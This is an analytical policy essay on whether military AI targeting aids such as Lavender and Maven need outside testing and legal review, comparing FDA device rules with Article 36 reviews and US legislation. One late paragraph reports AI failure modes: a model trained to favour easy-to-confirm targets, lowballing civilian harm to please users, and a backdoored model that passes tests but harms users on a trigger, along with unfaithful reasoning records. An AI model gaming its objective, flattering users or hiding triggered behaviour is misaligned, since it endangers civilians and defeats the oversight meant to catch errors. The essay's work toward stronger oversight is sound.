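Test cases have to resemble the cases the program will be used on. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical imaging, warns that models often rely on irrelevant parts of an image that correlate with a disease in the training data, so they seem better than they are until someone tests them on outside data. Maven's image models, trained on data from the US war in Afghanistan, did poorly at first in Ukraine, according to ARI. Varied training data does not fully solve the problem. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a system repeatedly tuned on one test site in temperate Europe may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered the tropics. Assaad and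 Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield.

Tests also have to be large. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent and representative trials, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 trials without a mistake, the true rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean about 130 mistakes in 13,000 nominations.

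**Known outcomes.** Someone has to find out whether the program was right. For the mammography program, a biopsy eventually shows this. An army can test case B, the image detector, by parking its own tanks, buses and decoys in a field. Case C is much harder to check, since it may never become clear whether a dead man belonged to an armed group. The 90 percent accuracy reported for Lavender rested on an intelligence unit's own judgment of who was a militant. For case D, two competent staffs could propose different targets from the same reports, and there may be no single right answer to compare with the planner's.

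The outcome recorded in the data also matters. One well-known model ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The data correctly showed fewer deaths among them, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, but a doctor who sent them home because of a low score could have killed them. A version of case C that learned from past strikes might likewise learn to predict very accurately whom officers approved as targets, including the people they approved by mistake.

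Earlier test results apply only if the program, its use and its surroundings stay roughly the same. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Maven began as a tool for analyzing video and its operators then adapted it for targeting through experimentation. An approval for video analysis would not cover targeting. In a war, the enemy also tries to make the tests obsolete. ARI mentions researchers who used a few pieces of tape to make an image program mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An enemy could alter a truck in a similar way, or tamper with the training data.

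Of the targeting aids, the image detector comes closest to meeting these conditions, at least for a known region and a known set of vehicles, while the program that scores people falls far short of them. Testers can count how many buses the detector mistakes for launchers without understanding its network.

### Opacity as a reason for testing

Assaad and Dorsey conclude that models whose reasoning nobody can examine are "ill-suited for military decision-making". That seems right for models that score people but too broad for models that detect tanks. Opacity alone does not prove that a system is unsafe, and a traceable system can still be dangerous. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot battery shot down an allied aircraft, the Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. ARI recounts that an officer then ordered launchers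 to "ready" as a precaution, which made the system fire automatically and caused a second friendly-fire incident. Engineers could explain exactly why the system fired, but the officer either did not know that it would or had forgotten.

Opacity removes one way of finding mistakes, because users who cannot follow a program's reasons cannot notice when one of them is wrong. They have to depend on someone else having checked for errors beforehand. The maker is a poor choice for that job if it is also keeping the method secret. The case for outside testing is therefore stronger for an opaque targeting aid than for a map of filed reports, even if the opaque program is more accurate.

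Simmons-Edler and colleagues use opacity in roughly this way when they propose extra scrutiny for any military system that both relies on machine learning with risks such as misidentifying targets or performing poorly in unfamiliar places, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. A network that schedules truck repairs would not qualify, even if its outputs were hard to explain.

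## Where medicine and targeting differ

The demand for outside tests of opaque targeting aids borrows its logic from medicine. The argument has three premises:

1. In both fields, software advises a trained professional about a grave and often irreversible act.
2. If the professional cannot examine the basis for the advice, the software in effect makes the decision.
3. Software that in effect makes such decisions needs a check, before anyone uses it, by someone other than its makers and users.

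If all three hold, targeting aids whose advice officers cannot examine need an outside check.

The first premise is sound, and the differences between medicine and targeting favor more oversight of targeting. A doctor who prescribes the wrong antibiotic can often change it the next day, but nobody can reverse a strike. Commanders might answer that more people review a nomination than a prescription, but extra reviewers catch extra mistakes only if they have more to examine than the same score. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes analysts who vetted Lavender's names, senior intelligence officers who made the final choice, and planners who decided how to attack. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) relies on the same press investigation but describes only one check on each name, which was whether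 the person was male.

The second premise is too strong. The passive approver whom Blanchard and Bruun fear is a worst case. An officer who cannot check a score of 87 can still refuse a strike because there are children in the house. The officer then relies on the software to determine whether the man is a fighter, but still decides whether to bomb a fighter in that house. The argument needs only the weaker premise that the officer cannot be relied on to catch the software's mistakes on the question it decides. If the software mistakes a taxi driver for a fighter, that error is enough to get him killed unlawfully.

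The third premise needs the most defense because an outside check is only one remedy. A military could instead show officers the evidence or stop using the program. It could also argue that the law already requires commanders to verify every target, and that its lawyers already review new weapons.

### What commanders must verify

The most relevant duties in the law of war here are distinction and precaution. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from fighters and military objects, and to aim only at the latter. Precaution requires them to take steps to avoid mistakes in doing so. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Wolf considers this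 rule likely to be customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty.

These duties apply no matter what the software is called. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use.

The meaning of "everything feasible" is less clear for someone who uses such a program. According to Wolf, most writing on the subject has concentrated on the time, knowledge and biases of the person at the screen. Wolf instead divides the process into stages. Lawyers decide which class of people, such as active members of an armed group, is a lawful target. Someone then chooses a method for sorting people into that class and the features to sort them by. After the software sorts them, forces must still identify and locate each person. A mistake can occur at any stage, but the officer sees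 only the later stages.

Lavender reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. Suppose that 1,000 people score above 80, of whom 100 are civilians, and that 400 score above 90, of whom 20 are civilians. A commander who sets the threshold at 80 instead of 90 adds 520 correct nominations and 80 wrong ones before any officer reviews a file. Choosing the higher threshold would be a precaution, and so would testing the program to find these numbers. Wolf concludes that such precautions, taken by people other than the operator, are possible and sometimes necessary.

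The law of war supports testing but is a poor substitute for it. A commander who used an untested program could hardly claim to have done everything feasible if there had been months to test it. But that duty falls on the people who plan or decide on attacks, and does not clearly apply to the company that built the software or the office that bought it. Less is also feasible when time is short. The rule gives nobody the power to keep a bad program out of service, and investigators usually apply it after people have died.

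Medicine has the same two layers of rules. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care whatever software they use, but Congress still kept device review for software they cannot check.

### Legal review before use

The nearest military counterpart to the FDA's review before sale is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

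| | FDA review of a device | Article 36 review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it safe and effective, or equivalent to a device already on sale? | Would its use break international law? |
| Reviewer | A separate federal agency | The state itself, through a committee, an official or even a field commander |
| Possible results | Authorization or refusal | Approval, conditions on use, or a finding that no lawful use exists |
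| Openness | The FDA publishes a list of authorized AI devices | Reviews are often classified |

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews. The United States is one of the few states outside the protocol that conduct them. It does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Assaad and Dorsey think it arguably is.

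Buchan expects legal reviewers to restrict an AI system if technical experts cannot satisfy them that it is explainable, predictable and secure. They could, for example, limit it to defensive use, to stable surroundings or to direct human control. He also doubts test results that come without an explanation, because a good record at telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". Like the general objection to opaque models, this doubt is more justified for case C, the program that scores people, than for a well-tested tank detector.

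A review of the tool can miss a problem in its use. Assaad and Dorsey believe that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, and that the problem was how the military used them. A reviewer might reasonably approve a program with a 10 percent error rate on condition that analysts investigate every name. Whether that approval was sound would then depend on how well the analysts investigated.

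Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers targeting aids at all, because the protocol does not define "means" or "method". On an older reading, "means" refers to the design of weapons and "methods" to their expected use, so software that injures nobody is not covered. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, proposed a wider reading, in which "means" includes non-weapon equipment, such as mine-clearing vehicles, that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force.

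Buchan adopts the wider reading and concludes that Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" are means of warfare, even though people made the final decisions. Buchan does not count software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross reaches a similar result by treating decision support built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use their weapons as a method. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that it was still debated what, apart from weapons, counts as a means of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun found in 2025 that states had yet to address the question systematically for decision support.

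The wider reading fits the text better, since "means" would otherwise add little to "weapon". It needs a limit, because fuel trucks and office networks also affect what a force can do. Klonowska (2022) proposes four criteria: whether use of the item could break international law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it interprets or filters information instead of only displaying it, and whether the military intends it for the conduct of hostilities. Target-recognition software meets the third criterion, but a camera feed does not. By these criteria, the image detector, the ranker of people and the language-model planner (cases B, C and D) would need a review, and the map of filed reports (case A) would not.

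This makes little difference under US policy, which requires legal review only for weapons and weapon systems. Whether a targeting aid needs review therefore depends on the disputed term "weapon system", as it does under the directive. A 1979 Army definition, which Buchan quotes, limits a weapon system to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". A separate program that produces a list of names would not meet that definition.

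### Who does the checking

Unlike the FDA, a military service may commission a targeting aid, test it, review its legality and then use it in a war it is trying to win. This strengthens the case for an outside check, because the service is judging a program it wants. A civilian regulator would lack access to secret intelligence and experience of combat, so the check would probably have to come from an office within government that has clearances but no stake in fielding the product.

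The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a separate Pentagon office that evaluates tests of major weapons, has filled this role for more than four decades. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has partly recovered. Legis1 reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the changes had weakened the office and affected its oversight of 173 weapon programs.

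For AI, responsibility lies with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A separate audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how that office handles "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The AI office counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized positions that month, and that officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The department leaves most of the work of reviewing AI projects to the military services and agencies, but they also lacked coordination. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the council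 that brings them together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan remained incomplete in April 2026.

GAO also surveyed 10 services and agencies about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, some projects were at an early stage, and GAO cautions that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department. The principles come from a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had therefore signaled that people should follow them but had not formally instructed them to (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,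 report shows*, 2026).

The division's mandate is also a problem. Officials told GAO that it was meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and also to streamline regulatory barriers. These aims can be compatible, since troops are more willing to use a program that works, but they conflict when a program tests badly and a commander wants to use it soon. In August 2025 the department also moved the AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, sees the move as a chance to deliver AI faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

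GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22, NPR reported. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This argument, like the case for approving strikes quickly, is much weaker when the target is a fixed building than when it is a threat to troops under fire.

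The audit counts against a new duty to review every targeting aid, though it does not weaken the case for oversight. Without more staff, such a duty would lead to long delays or cursory approvals. A few thorough reviews of the most dangerous programs would be more realistic.

### People who cannot refuse or complain

A patient can decline a treatment, ask for a second opinion, file a complaint or sue. The man on case C's list can do none of these because he does not know he is on it. If the strike kills him by mistake, his relatives have no equivalent of the FDA's adverse event reports, and the developer may never learn that the program was wrong. Some patients arrive unconscious and cannot consent either, but their doctors are still trying to help them.

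The people with the most reason to object to a targeting aid have no way to do so, which strengthens the case for oversight. Reviewers would also need different measures. The FDA assesses whether a medical device is safe and effective, but an effective strike kills the fighter it targets. A military reviewer would therefore have to count harm to the wrong people, and lawful harm to nearby civilians, separately from harm to the intended target.

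Armies do not ask enemy fighters to approve their weapons, but civilians keep their legal protection without having to consent to anything. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement by the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until new rules are in place. The group also wants states to recognize people's right to refuse the use of their personal data in such systems. That right would be hard to apply in a war, since actual fighters would be quick to claim it. Civilians could have a more practical say, though much later, if investigators accepted reports from residents and outside monitors after a strike.

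### Uncertain results, deception and rapid change

A hospital usually learns whether a patient had sepsis, but an army may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter. Medical outcomes can also be hard to interpret, since a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. Researchers can test the drug in a controlled trial, but no army could run one on strikes. The analysts who judge a strike's results also work for the force that approved it.

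This difference makes testing before use more important, because people can't correct a program for mistakes they never discover. For case C, though, the same lack of reliable records undermines the tests. A reviewer could not honestly certify an error rate and would have to refuse the program or restrict it, perhaps to suggesting people for analysts to investigate.

Enemies can study targeting software and deliberately try to defeat it. Doctors rarely face this problem because diseases do not deliberately evade detection, although patients sometimes mislead doctors, for instance to obtain opioids. Buchan notes that attackers can disguise objects or hack a system to redirect it against civilians. Enemies can also endanger civilians by changing their behavior, without any hacking. Lavender's inputs reportedly included frequent changes of residence. If fighters learned this and stayed put while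 families whose homes had been bombed kept moving, civilians would make up a larger share of the highest scorers.

Good results from last year are therefore weaker evidence in war than in medicine, and test teams need to include people who try to fool the software. Secrecy is also easier to justify in war. A doctor can read a published account of how a program works and where it fails, but an enemy could use the same kind of account of an image detector to choose a disguise. Cleared inspectors and congressional committees could see the test results instead, though this would sacrifice some public trust.

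Rapid change is the one difference that clearly weakens the case for copying the FDA's procedure. Maven's image models were failing in Ukraine, and months of review would have left analysts stuck with them. Assaad and Dorsey still want repeated legal reviews, because learning systems can change after deployment and users find new purposes for them, as they did with Maven. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change. For example, he would require one for cyber-defense software that gains the ability to strike back at an attacker's network, but not for a drone that is made smaller and lighter to save fuel.

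Buchan's test would catch Maven's shift from video analysis to targeting, but it might not catch a bad retraining. If developers retrain an image detector overnight to work in snow, its function stays the same, so a lawyer might see nothing material to review. Yet the detector could now mistake twice as many buses for missile launchers. An automatic test on a few thousand stored images, including many of buses, could reveal that before morning.

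## Which criteria should bring targeting aids under oversight

An automatic overnight test takes few resources, but a review in which officials can refuse a program takes staff and time, and government auditors found that the Pentagon's AI office was short of staff. Officials therefore need a good rule for selecting which targeting aids get such a review. The four medical criteria are an obvious candidate. A clinical program that fails any of them is a device, so each criterion can serve as a trigger, a condition that brings a program under oversight. A good trigger would catch dangerous programs, leave harmless ones alone and be hard for developers or commanders to sidestep.

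### Raw images and signals

A military version of criterion 1 would cover any program that processes data directly from a sensor, such as drone video, satellite pictures or radar returns. This would include case B, the image detector, and case E, the missile defense system. The criterion would be easy to apply because an engineer can say what kind of data a program takes in.

Case C, the program that scores people, is less clearly covered because its phone records come from a database. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a "pattern", and months of a phone's locations are more like the readings of a glucose monitor than a single laboratory result. But a rule written with cameras and radars in mind could easily miss these records, so it would have to state that records of people's movements and contacts count. Case D, the language-model planner, would not be covered as long as another program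 read the images and passed it text.

Any company could use the same loophole by splitting one product into a detector that labels vehicles and a ranker that receives only the labels, so that the ranker no longer processes images. Medicine has this gap too, but it does less harm there because the second program generally has to use results from a device that is legally on sale. A military ranker may rely on labels from a detector that has passed no outside test.

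A rule triggered by raw data would also direct reviewers to the wrong programs. It would certainly cover the image detector, which is the easiest targeting aid to test and whose analyst has a picture to look at. It might miss the program that ranks people, which is the hardest to test, yet it would cover software that only steadies a drone's video.

### Accepted information

Criterion 1 already covers raw data, so criterion 2 is useful for its requirement that accepted sources support the relevance of the information. A soldier's report of a rocket launcher is plainly relevant to whether to attack, but it is much less clear that a man's four changes of address are relevant to whether he is a fighter. A military trigger could cover programs that rely on inputs whose relevance nobody has established. It would cover case C even if the rule on raw data did not, and it would cover the planner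 if its reports contained similar indicators.

The trigger depends on the kind of information a program uses, so false or outdated information of an accepted kind would not set it off. For example, officers use lists of military sites every day, so a program that selected a school from such a list because its label was years out of date would not come under oversight.

It also matters who accepts an indicator. Doctors can look to journals and guidelines from outside their own hospital, but armed forces write much of their own intelligence doctrine and keep some of it secret. A service could issue a manual that calls frequent moves an accepted sign of membership in an armed group, and case C would then pass. To prevent this, the rule would have to require evidence, such as the indicator's error rate among people whose status investigators had established separately. If no such evidence exists,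 the program should stay under oversight.

### Single answers

Criterion 3 requires exempt software to give a professional options instead of one specific answer. If targeting aids that failed this criterion needed oversight, the rule would cover the missile defense system, which acts without waiting for anyone, and a planner that proposed a single target, weapon and time.

The planner's developer could get around the rule in an afternoon by having the program list three plans, two of them obviously worse. The commander would choose the same plan as before but have more to read. As calculated earlier, 20 reviewers handling 1,000 nominations would have 14.4 minutes for each nomination, so three plans would leave less than five minutes per plan. The rule could therefore make review slightly worse.

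The FDA's lists of options give alternatives for one patient. Case C's output looks similar, but its list of 50 names gives one answer about each of 50 men, that he is probably a fighter. If reviewers treated each man as a separate question, the program would fail criterion 3 for every man on the list. Its developer would presumably prefer to call the output a ranked list.

The more useful part of criterion 3 may be its requirement that the advice go to a professional. Rank alone does not qualify an officer to interpret call records or a radar image. Requiring oversight of software whose users lack certified training would have covered Maven, which went more than five years without a formal training program. The remedy would also be simple, since the service could train the users.

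### Evidence and time

Criterion 4 addresses the danger most directly, because it concerns whether the officer can notice a mistake. For targeting aids, it works best as two triggers for oversight, one for when the officer lacks the evidence behind a nomination and one for when the officer has the evidence but too little time to examine it.

The evidence trigger applies to case C if the screen shows only a score. It probably also applies to the planner, because a fluent explanation can leave out the old label that led to the proposal. The time trigger applies to the missile defense system. An analyst with a clear picture and a minute to look can check the image detector's boxes, but the time trigger would also apply to the detector if boxes arrived too fast for anyone to look at them.

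Both triggers concern what the program presents, so they don't cover what it omits. An analyst can study every box and still miss a playground the model didn't mark. The triggers also don't cover evidence that is visible but misleading, which led some physicians in the dermatology experiment to abandon correct answers.

A developer could attach 400 pages of records to each nomination and claim that the basis for it was available. A commander could write procedures that allow ten minutes to review each nomination, then set a quota that leaves only two. Both would avoid oversight if reviewers accepted written assurances, but not if the service had to plant errors in an exercise and report how many its own officers caught. The rule could presume that a program needs oversight and let the service rebut that presumption with test results.

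The table applies all of these triggers to the five cases. "Yes" means that the trigger would bring the program under oversight.

| Trigger | A: map | B: image detector | C: ranker of people | D: language-model planner | E: missile defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes raw images or signals (criterion 1) | No | Yes | Only if phone records count | Only if it reads images itself | Yes |
| Relies on inputs of unproven relevance (criterion 2) | No | No | Yes | Depends on its reports | No |
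| Gives one answer or acts by itself (criterion 3) | No | Yes, one label per object | Yes, if each person is a separate question | Yes with one plan, no with several | Yes |
| User cannot see the basis (criterion 4, opacity) | No | Usually no | Yes, if the screen shows only a score | Probably | Usually no |
| User lacks time to examine the basis (criterion 4, time) | No | Depends on the pace | Yes, unless each check gets hours | Depends on the deadline | Yes |

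The image detector and the missile defense system both set off the triggers for raw data and single answers, although one only draws boxes and the other fires missiles. These two triggers therefore indicate little about how dangerous a program is. The evidence and time triggers indicate more, but several of their entries depend on how a military uses the program, which a reviewer can't learn from the product alone.

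### One failure or several

Medicine's rule that one failure is enough to require oversight would exempt only the map in the table. A rule that required a program to set off every trigger would cover at most some versions of the ranker of people and the planner.

Suppose a military has 20 dangerous programs and 200 harmless ones. Each of two triggers flags 80 percent of the dangerous programs and 20 percent of the harmless ones, and the two triggers err independently.

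| Rule | Dangerous programs caught | Dangerous programs missed | Harmless programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger is enough | 19 | 1 | 72 |
| Both triggers are needed | 13 | 7 | 8 |

If either trigger is enough to require review, an office that could handle 20 programs a year would need more than four years to review all 91 that qualify. If both are needed, the office could finish in about a year but would never review seven dangerous programs. Real triggers overlap, so the actual difference would be smaller. Evasion would increase the difference again, because a developer who is covered only when both triggers apply can escape review by avoiding either one.

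The broad rule is workable in medicine because most devices face requirements much lighter than a clinical trial, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software that fails only criterion 3. A broad rule for targeting aids would need similarly graded oversight, or it would overwhelm reviewers.

The rule would also need a sensible scope, which could be software that interprets or filters information to help choose whom or what to attack, or with which weapon. Within that scope, a lack of either evidence or time would be enough to require more than basic testing. The map of filed reports would not be covered because it only displays information. Raw data and single answers would no longer determine whether a program was covered, but they could still help reviewers decide what to test.

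### Intended use and actual use

Suppose a headquarters buys a planning program to prepare target lists for a possible war. The staff have weeks for each list and can read every source, so the program passes review easily. When the war starts, they use the same program, with its code unchanged, to clear 300 nominations within a day.

A rule based on intended use, like the FDA's, would still treat this program as a tool for unhurried planning. But reviewers can apply such a rule before anyone uses the program, and developers know in advance what they have to prove. A rule based only on actual use would not apply until after the first hurried strikes, and the evidence would be in classified records.

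Blanchard and Bruun explain why intention is a weak guide. Because settings and orders can change what a system does, they suggest that any distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support may have to be dynamic or specific to a use. In the worst case they describe, operators oversee advisory software in name only, and it becomes a de facto autonomous weapon. They also point to experimental programs that connect decision support to fire control, so that software can automatically cue a weapon for its user. There is then less to stop a wrong output from leading to a strike.

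The two approaches can be combined. Intended use would determine the proof a program needs before fielding, and the approval would set conditions, such as the region, the kinds of target, the evidence on the screen and a minimum time for each nomination. The software can record how long each nomination stays open and how often officers reject nominations. If the approval requires ten minutes and the records show a median of 40 seconds, the program does not meet its conditions and needs another review. The directive already works somewhat like this for semi-autonomous weapons, which need approval before commanders use them in a way that would have required senior review.

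The records would not prove that an officer was thinking. An officer can leave a file open for ten minutes while doing something else, and would have a reason to if inspectors checked only the time spent. Tests with planted errors are harder to cheat. Commanders would also need a way to exceed the conditions in an emergency, but they could report each exception, as the department must already report waivers of senior review.

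### The case for the present rules

The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". There is a good case for this, since the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever tool suggested them. Responsibility is also clearest when it rests on one commander. Certifying the software could blur it, because a commander who bombed the wrong building could answer that officials in Washington had approved the program. The West Point experiment gives this worry some support, since cadets followed an adviser almost twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested.

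Simmons-Edler and colleagues disagree with this position. They say its defenders rely on testing, training and sound design instead of direct human control over every use of force. They acknowledge that many people find this approach more practical when events move faster than humans can respond, or when a swarm is too large for anyone to follow. Militaries also have their own reasons to reject bad tools. Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to the directive, because he trusts the military to put reliability first.

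That trust is more reasonable for weapons than for advice. A crew soon notices when a missile misses, but a strike may look like a success when the missile hits a man whom software wrongly identified as a fighter. The safeguards that defenders of the present rules rely on also belong mainly to weapon systems, so a separate targeting program may have none of them.

Command responsibility has also traditionally depended on a large staff. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, which provides checks and balances. AI may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision. A commander whose software has replaced most of those planners has the same legal responsibility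 but fewer people who might object, and may no longer have the means to fulfil it. This is the main reason to doubt that existing law is enough.

### Extending the directive

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, propose that the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 to cover such software. They call it a flawed presumption that these systems preserve human judgment, since the software structures the choice before a person sees it. Their version of the directive would:

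- name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations of lethal force;
- require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle;
- preserve readable records of the program's reasoning;
- make legal review compulsory by treating the software as a means or method of warfare.

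The memo also lists failures that can occur even when a program isn't connected to a weapon. Training might accidentally reward a program for choosing targets that are easy to confirm over ones that matter. A program might underestimate civilian harm because its users prefer low estimates. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in every test and harms its users only when a particular signal appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that such hidden behavior has survived standard safety measures in research. If so, even good testing before use is not enough, and someone has to keep monitoring the program afterwards.

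The directive is a natural place for these rules because it already provides for named officials, realistic testing and emergency waivers. Extending it to cover decision support would also remove the need to decide whether Maven is a weapon, but would achieve little without new requirements on the evidence and time officers have.

Careful review at every stage could be difficult. If 20 reviewers had to check 1,000 nominations in a 12-hour shift and split their time equally among the four points where a person can intervene in Maven's process, each check would get 3.6 minutes. That might be enough for a tank in a field, but not for a man in case C. A better rule would have reviewers spend most of their time on the stage where a mistake is most likely.

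Reasoning records would help investigators, although those produced by language models often leave out what influenced an answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly anticipate this problem, suggesting that purchasing rules could require faithful records and make suppliers declare the limits of what anyone can interpret. Judging by the hint experiments, few suppliers of language models could honestly promise faithful records, but all of them could declare those limits.

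### Separate rules, or rules based on behavior

Targeting aids could instead have a policy of their own, because they fail differently from autonomous weapons. A military can control an autonomous weapon by restricting its targets, area and running time, or by giving someone a switch to stop it, but these controls don't help an officer who believes a wrong label from a targeting aid.

Blanchard and Bruun draw this contrast in detail but do not conclude that targeting aids must have separate rules. They see three options for international negotiations: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a dedicated process, or take no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of these and that the choice will depend on political and institutional appetite. They recommend only that states consider whether they need a dedicated process.

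In their analysis, each option has a drawback. Talks on autonomous weapons have built up a decade of expertise, but they have mostly avoided singling out AI, and they would have to either cover very little decision support or take on too much to handle well. A new process could draw on experience with AI in health care and policing, but it would take time and might produce rules that duplicated or contradicted those from the other talks. General talks on military AI are flexible but unlikely to produce detailed safeguards. The Pentagon would face a similar problem with two separate policies, because the same image detector might run on both an armed drone and an analyst's workstation, under different rules for the same mistake.

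Simmons-Edler and colleagues avoid this by ignoring how a system is labelled. They set two conditions, that the system uses machine learning with risks particular to AI and that it plays a part in decisions or advice on lethal force. These apply whether or not a human oversees the system. Project Maven and Lavender are among the existing systems they list as meeting both conditions. The conditions would also cover the image detector, the planner and a ranker of people that learned from data.

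The rule covers only systems that meet both conditions, which leaves two gaps. Suppose the system that ranks people used a formula an analyst had written by hand, with 20 points for each call to a known fighter and 15 for each change of address. The rule would not cover it because it contains no machine learning, though its scores could be just as wrong. The rule would also not cover an older missile defense system that followed fixed rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues intend this second exclusion, since they want to separate modern AI from conventional automation that behaves more predictably. The first is harder to defend, because a wrong score puts a man on the list in the same danger whether a formula or a neural network produced it.

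They also rank performance in real conditions above interpretability, for which they see no good standard in complex models. This suits the image detector, which a military could approve based on large, realistic tests even if nobody could explain its network. It doesn't help with the program that ranks people. Testers often cannot establish who was a fighter, so that program may lack both a convincing explanation and a convincing test.

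### The House proposal

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed almost the extension that Rosen and Anderson-Samways wanted. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the annual defense bill, would give the Secretary of Defense a year to revise the directive and related policies. The revised policies would have to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and also AI systems meant to inform, propose or "materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. Its examples are planning, target development, weapon selection and recommendations to engage.

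This would cover cases B, C and D, whether or not they were part of a weapon, provided that each counted as AI. The map would stay outside because it contains no AI, and the missile defense system would be covered as a weapon. The secretary would have to include eight elements in the policies:

1. criteria for sorting systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use;
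2. rules on approval, validation, oversight and permitted use for each category;
3. rules on operator intervention, override and resilience;
4. rules on auditing, tracing and accountability;
5. procedures for fielding systems quickly after important changes to software, models, data or setting;
6. safeguards and notifications for systems with only conditional or temporary approval;
7. testing and training in proportion to the risk;
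8. periodic review of approved systems and uses.

Twice a year until the end of 2032, the secretary would have to tell Congress which systems and uses the department had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Covering uses as well as systems would let reviewers treat hurried targeting differently from slow planning, even when both use the same software. But the scope depends on what a system is "intended" to do, so a tool bought for another purpose might never be reviewed. Military operations could continue while the department wrote the new rules.

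The text sets no minimum for any of this. The word "appropriate" qualifies three of the eight elements, and the secretary decides which category a program belongs in. It does not require that an officer be able to examine the basis for a nomination. A secretary could use this text to build a strict system, or could put most targeting aids in a category that required little more than a log.

Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the provision would be a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, said that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved. The fifth element partly addresses that concern. ARI, which wants stronger regulation, credited the bill with beginning to update the department's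 policies but said it lacked clear standards for testing, evaluating and deploying advanced AI. That objection is harder to answer, because the text leaves almost every standard to the department.

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a bill that includes a framework for AI and autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework would require systems to let people supervise, intervene and return to manual control, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. The office that independently evaluates major weapons would check whether systems worked in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A central repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The framework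 also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of new technologies.

The records may be the most valuable part for targeting aids. They would give investigators a starting point after a wrong strike, which is important when the victims' families have no way to report a faulty program. Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff's separate HALO Act would also require records of how the military selected targets, and would require a human commander to have the final say over what autonomous weapons do. The second requirement would add little for targeting aids, since a person already approves the targets they nominate.

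A provision from Senator Mark Kelly in the Senate bill would also write the directive into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who attributes the interest in Congress to fear of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". A targeting aid always has such a decision-maker, so lawmakers responding to that fear can easily overlook these aids. If Congress wrote the directive's present definitions into law without extending them to advisory software, that gap would be harder to close.

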